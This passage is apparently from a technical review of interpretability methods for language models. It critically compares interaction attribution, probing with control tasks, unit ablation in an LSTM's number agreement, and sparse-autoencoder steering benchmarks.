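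But this baseline only works because the researchers already knew that the two bracket types are interchangeable and that opening brackets must stay opening brackets. Although the Shapley index is a data-driven method and its formula contains nothing specific to brackets, the choice of replacement relied on a hypothesis about them. That does no harm in a test with a known answer, but someone trying to discover the rule would need to know most of it already. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that the swap depends strongly on the task and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for natural language.

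Using samples that fit the remaining brackets gives close to perfect results without an explicit swap. However, Jumelet and Zuidema drew these samples by generating every valid string up to a certain length and picking those that agreed with the brackets still in place, which also assumes the grammar is known. For real text, they suggest using a second language model, which would bring in whatever that model has learned about the language.

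The evidence is mixed on whether replacements should fit the words that remain. Fitted replacements created a false interaction in the "Los Angeles" example. They gave better scores for brackets but had no advantage in a third language, made up of palindromes. In that language, samples that ignored the remaining symbols gave perfect scores for group ablation and both Shapley indices, while fitted samples lowered the group ablation score to 0.939. Replacing with zeros again did badly, with most methods scoring below chance.

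Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the correct interactions. This conclusion is too strong for the first language, where each method has one perfect score, but it fits the results for brackets and palindromes fairly well. They left out methods based on contextual decomposition because, they say, those methods only let neighbouring words interact.

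### Did the networks have to learn the rules?

A network could reach 100% accuracy on the bracket task by counting, without keeping track of which bracket closes which. A valid string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". Jumelet and Zuidema made each invalid string by changing a single bracket into a different one, which always makes at least one of these pairs unequal. Perfect accuracy on brackets therefore doesn't strictly require the rules, although the argument for trusting these tests assumes that it does.

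The perfect scores suggest that the network did more than count. A counting network would treat every ")" in a string alike, so with swapped brackets each "(" would interact equally with all of them, and its matching bracket would not reliably rank first. But this argument assumes that the interaction scores are reliable, which is what the network was meant to test. A more direct check would be to give the network strings such as "([)]", which have the right number of each bracket but are nested incorrectly.

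### Grammar in a real language model

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a transformer they had trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. No one knows which interactions it uses, so they compared its interaction scores with a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "the sugar", the parent of "the" is "sugar". A high ARR means words tend to interact most strongly with their parents.

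The best score was 0.757, for group ablation with a padding token as the baseline. When random words replaced the padding, the score fell to 0.518, about chance. The Shapley interaction index did best with zeros, at 0.746. Zeros had been among the worst baselines for the artificial languages, so those tests were a poor guide to choosing a baseline here.

Even 0.757 is hard to interpret, because a word's parent is often close to it in the sentence. On one of the paper's examples, "I mixed the sugar into the butter", group ablation scores 0.93. If we ignore the network and rank the other words only by their distance from each word, with ties sharing a rank, we get an ARR of 0.72, assuming "into" depends on "mixed". One sentence is weak evidence, but a method should clearly beat this rule before we credit it with finding grammar, and the paper does not report the comparison.

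ARR was also lower for longer sentences (rank correlation −0.38). Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to longer sentences having more words that could outrank the parent. But ARR already divides by the number of competitors, and random scores would average about 0.5 at any length, so the decline probably reflects a weaker match with the parse. ARR had a correlation of only 0.14 with the model's prediction of whether the sentence was acceptable, which Jumelet and Zuidema take to mean that the extracted structure accounts for only part of what the model does.

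Jumelet and Zuidema offer two possible explanations for the difference between the artificial languages and English. Either success on the artificial languages does not predict success on a larger model, or it does and RoBERTa relies less on dependency structure than they expected. Both would produce low scores, so the scores cannot show which is correct. They call this the *attribution generalisation problem*, the problem of extending a guarantee of faithfulness from a small controlled setting to a large language model. They regard it as unsolved, but warn against concluding from one study that small tests can never be informative.

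The parse may also be the wrong standard. Jumelet and Zuidema assume that a word should interact most with its parent, but note that other interactions probably matter too. In "not a very interesting film", combining "not" with "interesting" should help a sentiment model, regardless of how the phrase is parsed.

### Grammar after accounting for distance

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, did compare word pairs at equal distances. They used contextual decomposition to measure how far an LSTM combines two words in a way that doesn't reduce to adding them up. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the inside parts for two words in focus separately, and $h_{A\cup B}$ is the inside part for both together, their measure of *interdependence* is

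$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The numerator is the interaction surplus, computed on the network's internal state instead of its output. For example, if the separate parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the joint part is (1, 2), the surplus is (0, 1), and the interdependence is 1/2.24 = 0.45. Because a length has no sign, the measure cannot distinguish reinforcement from reversal. The measure also shows that contextual decomposition can handle words that are not neighbours, although the artificial-language tests left it out on the grounds that it could not.

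Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM on Wikipedia text and applied the measure to English sentences with dependency parses. They counted the links between two words in the parse. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

Interdependence was highest for words that were close together in the sentence, but among pairs at the same distance, it generally fell as the number of links grew. This trend held for both content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions, and was clearer for words further apart. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, found the same trend with the measure computed from logits. These results are better evidence of a connection with grammar than a raw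 ARR, although the paper plots averages without summarising the size of the effect.

Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that the measure inherits a weakness from contextual decomposition. The inside part still depends somewhat on the words outside the focus, so the measure assigns some of the interaction to the wrong part.

### A planted rule the network learned differently

Saphra and Lopez also trained LSTMs on artificial text with a rule modelled on "either ... or". A special opening symbol was always followed by a closing symbol a fixed number of places later, whatever filler phrase came between them.

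The experiment compared two versions of the training text, each a million symbols long with about a thousand examples of the rule. In one version, every filler was a random string that appeared only inside the rule. In the other, the fillers came from a list of 100 phrases that were also common elsewhere in the text, so the network could memorise them.

The network trained on familiar fillers learned sooner to predict the closing symbol, but it failed when the test text contained new fillers. Its interdependence scores were consistent with this failure, as the opening symbol and the filler interacted much more strongly than in the network trained on unfamiliar fillers. This interaction grew during training. The network had apparently learned to recognise the opening symbol and the filler together instead of ignoring the filler.

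The rule a network follows can differ from the rule in the data. Here, changing the filler showed, independently of the decomposition, that the network depended on it. A test that counted this interaction as a mistake because the rule in the data doesn't contain it would therefore have been wrong.

Saphra and Lopez also make a claim that depends more on the method. When they kept only the opening symbol's inside part, it predicted the closing symbol even with new fillers, and earlier in training than in the other network. They infer that the network with familiar fillers had learned the rule after all and used the familiar phrases as a scaffold. But the whole network did not predict the closing symbol in these cases. As with the verb accuracies from generalised contextual decomposition, the result relies on a sum that the network never computes separately.

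### Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, ran a similar study on two transformers. GPT-2 is autoregressive, predicting each word from the words before it, while BERT is a masked model that fills a gap using the words on both sides. They estimated the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia text. They computed it separately for each entry of the model's output and took the length of the resulting vector, so their measure, like Saphra and Lopez's, has no sign.

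In both models, tokens interacted less when they were far from each other and when they were far from the word the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues therefore held both distances fixed and computed the rank correlation between interaction strength and the number of links in the parse.

In GPT-2, all the statistically significant correlations were negative, so tokens closer in the parse tended to interact more. These correlations were small, between −0.05 and −0.09, although the paper's introduction calls the relationship strong. Even at −0.09, the number of links accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. In BERT, the significant correlations were equally small but not all negative, ranging from −0.09 to 0.04.

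Earlier versions of the study found the opposite difference between the two models. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) found the stronger link with syntax in BERT, and the abstract of a workshop version, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, also describes masked models as relying more on syntax. The most obvious difference in setup is that the 2024 version cut its texts to 50 tokens and the 2025 version to 20. A result that reverses under such a change is not a safe basis for saying which kind of model uses more grammar. The reversal is also a reason to doubt how much of RoBERTa's 0.757 would remain after controlling for distance, since RoBERTa is a masked model like BERT.

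The findings on idioms are more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find idioms like "close call", in which neither word has its usual meaning, and fixed expressions like "near miss", whose words keep theirs. If models simply treated words that often occur together as a unit, both kinds should show strong interactions. In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens in the same expression interacted more than other tokens at the same distances, and the interaction was stronger in the idioms than in the other fixed expressions.

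The comparison with "near miss" makes frequent co-occurrence a less likely explanation. The earlier versions also found stronger interactions within fixed expressions, although in 2024 the effect appeared in GPT-2 only at larger distances. All of these results are correlations, as Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge, and both models are much smaller than the leading language models.

### Other ways to plant an interaction

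Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that adds a step to the grey-box approach. The researchers insert marker words into the training data that reveal the correct label. They confirm that the trained model relies on these words, then test whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The bracket networks lacked this confirmation. The protocol concerns single words, but one could also plant a pair of markers that change the label only when they appear together.

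Another option is to write the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models with known behaviour, including one in which a switch changes the weight on another input, which resembles negation. As an invented example, suppose an input of 0.8 has weight 1 with the switch off and −1 with it on. The output is then 0.8 with the switch off and −0.8 with it on, so removing the switch by turning it off gives it a contribution of −1.6.

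The benchmark defines its correct answers by such removals, with zero as the baseline for both inputs. If "on" were the switch's neutral state, the switch's contribution would be 0 instead. A method that uses a different baseline can therefore score badly on the benchmark without being wrong about the network.

Rank-based tests such as ARR cannot measure how often a method reports interactions that do not exist, because some pair always ranks first, even in a network that only adds up its inputs. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, audits of how language models answer questions when they take on different personas. It uses the answers of three models to construct datasets in which traits such as gender identity and sexual orientation have separate effects but no interaction. Any interaction that a method reports there is a false positive. The benchmark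 then shifts the answers for chosen combinations of traits by a known amount and measures how many of these planted interactions each method finds. Because the interactions are in the data rather than inside a network, the benchmark cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to a model's computation. But a version of the bracket test could include the same kind of control, using a network trained on a task that requires no interactions.

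## How do probes and ablations compare with decomposition?

Researchers can check an explanation method by testing it on invented languages or by comparing its findings with those of other methods on the same network. Three studies allow the second kind of check, although nobody planned them as a comparison. All three examined how the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues chooses between singular and plural verbs. The first trained probes, the second removed units, and the third, a study of default reasoning by Jumelet and colleagues, used generalised contextual decomposition (GCD).

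### Reading number from the states

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran the network on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between the subject and the verb. At each word they recorded ten vectors: the memory, the output state and the three gates, in both layers. They labelled each vector by whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural, and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each of the ten components. Each probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from a vector $h$, where the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are learned, and predicts "plural" if the result is above zero.

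They tested the probes on other sentences, which they split by whether the LSTM had assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of states from which each probe predicted the correct grammatical number. Guessing would give 50%.

| Component | Layer 1, LSTM right | Layer 1, LSTM wrong | Layer 2, LSTM right | Layer 2, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
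| Memory | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
| Output state | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Forget gate | 69 | 55 | 86 | 61 |
| Input gate | 68 | 56 | 86 | 60 |
| Output gate | 69 | 56 | 87 | 60 |

Grammatical number was easiest to read from the second layer, especially from its memory and output state. The probes did much worse on sentences that the LSTM got wrong. This suggests that both depend on some of the same information, but the evidence is only correlational.

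The probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb. To find out what happens in between, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. Probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well across that span, but a probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words. The network seems to store grammatical number in one form at the subject and convert it to a different, more stable form a word later.

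In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. A probe with no information about number would score about 50%, so a lower score means it was detecting the opposite number, probably that of the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues instead write that the states after the attractor contain no information about number.

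### Correcting the states

Giulianelli and colleagues then used their probes to change the network's states. They stopped the LSTM after the subject, compared the probe's answer with the correct one, and moved the memory and output state slightly in the direction that would improve the answer. With the usual loss function for a linear probe, the change is

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y-p)\,w$$

where $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural", $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $\eta$ was 0.5. If a probe gives a singular subject a 60% probability of being plural, the state moves by $-0.3w$. The LSTM then reads the rest of the sentence as usual.

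This raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on a set of difficult sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type. Giulianelli and colleagues call this a large increase, but there are only 41 original sentences, so the gain on them is from 32 correct answers to 35. The gain on the 369 nonsense sentences, from 261 to 279, is better evidence, although each original has nine nonsense versions with the same structure.

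Before the correction, for example, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75) after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The correction lowered "suggest" to −6.44 and left "suggests" almost unchanged at −5.69. It also barely affected the probabilities of the words in between, so it seems to have changed the predicted grammatical number without disturbing much else.

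The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot improve a language model in ordinary use. It does show that the network's later computation responds to the direction the probe found. The paper does not report a comparison with equally large changes in random directions, which would have made this more convincing.

### Removing units one at a time

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) began with a different hypothesis, that the network stores number in only a few of its units. If so, removing one of those units should badly damage agreement. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested the network on their own sentence sets, which Jumelet and colleagues later reused.

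Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular subjects. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentences | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy openly and deliberately greets" | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The same with plural subjects | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
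| Singular subject, singular attractor | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Plural subject, plural attractor | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Plural subject, then a name | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No single unit was essential for simple sentences such as "The boy greets". Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a linear model to read the subject's grammatical number from the rest of the network, leaving out units 776 and 988. It succeeded for a few words after the subject but failed once a second noun appeared. They identified ten units that likewise track the number of the latest noun. Removing all ten hurt performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

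Removing units one at a time can therefore miss information that the network stores in several places. Testing every pair would also have been impractical, because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs. A decoding experiment was needed to suggest which ten units to remove together.

Setting a unit to zero raises the baseline problem again, this time inside the network instead of in the text. According to Lakretz and colleagues, the singular unit lets information into its memory only when the subject is singular. Its memory should then stay near zero after a plural subject, so setting it to zero roughly signals to later parts of the network that no singular subject has occurred.

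### Can a probe read what the model never uses?

The standard objection to probes is that reading a property from a state does not show that the model uses it. Suppose each state has two entries, both −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and the final layer uses only the first. A probe that uses the second entry would always predict the subject's number correctly, even though that entry has no effect on the verb.

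A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. Because the labels follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can only memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

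They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older LSTM language model. On the real task, a small neural network scored 97.3% and a linear probe 97.2%. On the random labels, the neural network scored 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%, so their selectivities were 4.5 and 26.0. The neural network's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

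Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to recognise from the first layer. Giulianelli and colleagues reported no such control for the layers they probed. Memorising words could help their probes at "boys", which reveals the answer, but would help less at a preposition several words later.

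A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.5% on the control task's random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the control task's assumption that a model's states cannot contain the information for a random task. Each random label depends only on its word, so a state that identifies the word contains that information. High accuracy on the control task may therefore reflect the model as well as the probe.

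Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to test for other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperform this control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

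*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Even then, the model may not use it. To test for use, one has to change the states and see whether the output changes. One option is to *erase* the information by removing the part of each state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

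Another is to *swap* it, replacing that part with the corresponding part from a sentence with the opposite number. In the two-entry example, erasing or swapping the second entry would leave every verb unchanged, while doing the same to the first would change the verbs. The probe's accuracy would be perfect in both cases.

An erasure that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has an effect. The Gulordava LSTM has two long-range units and ten others that track the number of the latest noun, so number could still be readable from one direction after another is erased. Checking this requires training a new probe after each erasure. An effect can also be misleading, as it was for one of the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov forced to a high value in Pythia.

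### Three accounts of the same network

The three studies agree on several points. Probes decode grammatical number most accurately from the second layer, which contains both long-range units. Probing also revealed a representation of number that stays stable between the subject and the verb. The two units are a likely mechanism for this stability, because they retain the subject's number while the model processes other nouns.

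Lakretz and colleagues also found what controls the two number units. They trained a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, then identified the units that contributed most to the prediction. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its unusually strong connections to the number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut, so the number units keep what they have stored until the verb arrives. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that unit 1150 followed the main subject and verb in this way across different sentence structures.

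This finding supports the IN set of Jumelet and colleagues, which attributes content to the subject even when other words control the gates it passes through. In this network, "near the car" appears to help keep open the gates that preserve the grammatical number of "boys".

The studies are harder to reconcile on how errors arise. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network often stores grammatical number badly from the start. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units were almost always right, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and they suspect interference from the units that track the most recent noun. The cause of the errors remains open because the two studies used different sentences and Lakretz and colleagues give no figures for their observation.

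Neither study looked for a default, and a number probe would have had difficulty finding one. Suppose singular subjects put −2 into a state and plural subjects put in +2. A linear probe separates them perfectly with $b = 0$. If singular subjects instead leave the state at 0 and plural subjects put in 4, the same weights separate them perfectly with a different $b$. The probe's accuracy is 100% in both cases because $b$ absorbs the difference, although only the second network represents singular as the absence of a mark.

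The ablation results test more directly whether the network defaults to singular verbs, but they are mixed. Removing the plural unit reduced accuracy on plural subjects with plural attractors to 78.3%. Removing the singular unit reduced accuracy on singular subjects with singular attractors by less than 10%, which fits a singular default. But when the attractor and subject differed in number, removing either unit brought accuracy close to chance. A network with a strong singular default should have kept choosing singular verbs without its singular unit, unless the plural attractor outweighed the default.

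Lakretz and colleagues expected the opposite fallback. They reasoned that a network relying on word frequency would tend to choose plural verb forms, which are more common in English. Both tendencies can exist in one network, because the output intercepts favour plural verbs, while GCD attributes a preference for singular verbs to the gate constants.

### How the default came to light

Jumelet and colleagues first computed the contribution matrices, which did not require them to name a default. The low contribution of singular subjects surprised them, and they then treated the default as a hypothesis. They tested it by choosing interaction sets, which gave them predictions that could turn out to be false.

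The first step depended partly on hypotheses. The averaged matrices were readable because every sentence followed the same template, with a subject, an attractor and a verb that the researchers had chosen in advance. The pronoun sentences had looser templates, and Jumelet and colleagues decided that averaging over all the words would not give a clear picture.

The second step was not fully independent either. It added two sentence sets that the averaged matrices had not covered, but it used the same network and split it the same way. An error in the split could therefore produce both the pattern and its apparent confirmation, and comparing the two steps cannot reveal it. This is why removing plural marks in other models mattered so much for the singular default.

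### Missing a question, or seeing too many answers

A hypothesis-driven study can answer only the question it was designed to answer. In 2018, probes showed in detail where the LSTM stores number, but nothing in the results suggested that the network might treat singular and plural differently. In the labels, they were two equal categories. Someone could have designed a probing experiment to compare them, but only after suspecting a difference.

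Data-driven methods can mislead because a large set of scores nearly always contains something that looks meaningful. If the scores of all 820 phrases in a forty-word review were random noise, the highest would still be about three standard deviations above the average, and a reader could probably think of a reason why that phrase matters. The risk grows when researchers can also choose the baseline, the interaction set and the examples to print.

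Lakretz and colleagues made a similar choice when they picked two number units out of 1,300. But a fall of 44 points on 600 sentences is far too large to be an accident of sampling, and they found the main results again in networks trained from different starting points. The case for unit 1150 depends more on judgement, because it was the clearest of several candidates and they could not easily interpret the others. Its strong connections to the number units are a separate reason to take it seriously.

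A researcher can reduce the second risk by finding a pattern in one set of sentences and testing it on another set, preferably with another network too. When Kersten and colleagues applied GCD to retrained LSTMs, the subject's contributions no longer matched the 2019 pattern. The mismatch was informative because the earlier claim was definite enough to check.

### What the analyst has to decide first

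Every method in this comparison requires decisions before it can produce a number.

| | Probe | Ablation | Contextual decomposition | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | the labels | the test sentences | none | none |
| Part to examine | layer, component and position | units, alone or in groups | phrase in focus | words or groups of words |
| Treatment of shared effects | none | whether to remove units together | interaction set and order of the intercept | formula, and which other words stay |
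| Baseline | none for reading | value that replaces the unit | zero inputs and the network's initial state | replacement for missing words |
| Output to explain | none | choice between two verbs | chosen logits | chosen logit or probability |

Jumelet and colleagues initialized the LSTM with the state that remains after it processes a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, rather than with zeros, because this gave better results. The INTERCEPT\* score therefore includes any contribution from that initial state.

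Sarpong and Commey describe the decisions behind word-level attribution more mathematically. The decisions are what absence means, what the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which nearby inputs count, and what quantity passes through the network. Contextual decomposition also requires choosing the interaction set.

Another decision is how to group the words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users select the phrases to be scored. It removes different combinations of these phrases, collects ten answers from the model for each version, and estimates a Shapley value for each phrase from how often a chosen answer appears.

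In one example, GPT-4o-mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who likes beef but refuses to eat raw meat, and it correctly answers no. Scoring whole sentences gave a rough explanation with a fidelity of 0.77, where fidelity measures how quickly the answer changes as the highest-scoring words are removed or added. Fidelity rose to 0.96 after the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish".

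Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning. The Shapley values do not quite show this, because the model might output "no" if "tartare" and "raw meat" each counted against the restaurant separately. The interaction surplus would help show whether the model combined the two phrases.

They also asked four people with machine learning experience to choose the most helpful of three explanations. The judges preferred the user-made groups 64% of the time and the two automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time. There were only four judges, and helpfulness measures plausibility, but the result suggests that people find explanations easier to use when the phrases are ones a person would choose.

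When a model generates text, attribution also requires deciding whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution should specify five things: the score it explains, what it holds fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. Changing which features can receive credit changes the question that an attribution method answers. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", the method gives much of it to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the English prompt can receive credit, the same method gives most of it to "black".

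Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 short questions. When all earlier tokens were eligible for credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% and the question 25%. A reader looking for the part of the question that mattered could easily misread such a map. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63.

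Nguyen held these tokens fixed by putting the real words into the baseline, as in the earlier example, where the baseline for "not interesting" contained "interesting". The baseline is not one of the five items, although the experiments always specify it.

The choice of score made a similar difference. Rankings that explained the same word's logit and log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, while those for log-probability and probability had a correlation of 0.47. These results come from one method and mainly one model, and they concern single tokens. Attributing phrase interactions would also require stating the baseline and the rule for shared effects.

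### Supervised probes against learned features

Recent tests on larger models compare probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe detects a property named in advance, whereas an SAE learns features without labels, and researchers name them afterwards. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that did or did not express it.

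The first task was to detect the concept from the model's internal states. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The second task was *steering*, which means changing the states to make the model write about the concept. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

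| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's states | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

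Probes were clearly better than SAEs at detection but worse at steering. A direction that separates texts well may not be the one that changes the model's output. This is the same objection raised earlier against probes, now supported by measurements from a larger model.

The detection result is weaker evidence about SAE features than it first appears. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of those features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow. When they used labelled texts to choose a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the gap comes from finding the right feature. Word counts alone score 0.914, so a method can score highly on these texts with little knowledge of the model.

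In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as prompting. However, they first filtered the features by estimated steering performance and kept only the 50 best matches. Their result therefore shows that an SAE contains some good steering features, but gives less evidence about how often it has one for a concept that somebody needs.

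In both studies, the better SAE results came from adding labels to a list of features that had been learned without them. Probes need a concept specified in advance, while an SAE can find features that nobody had named. Wu and colleagues say the two approaches can complement each other.

Both studies test single concepts, not interactions. A probe for negation and a probe for praise could each score 0.94 without showing whether the model combines the two concepts when it processes "not interesting".
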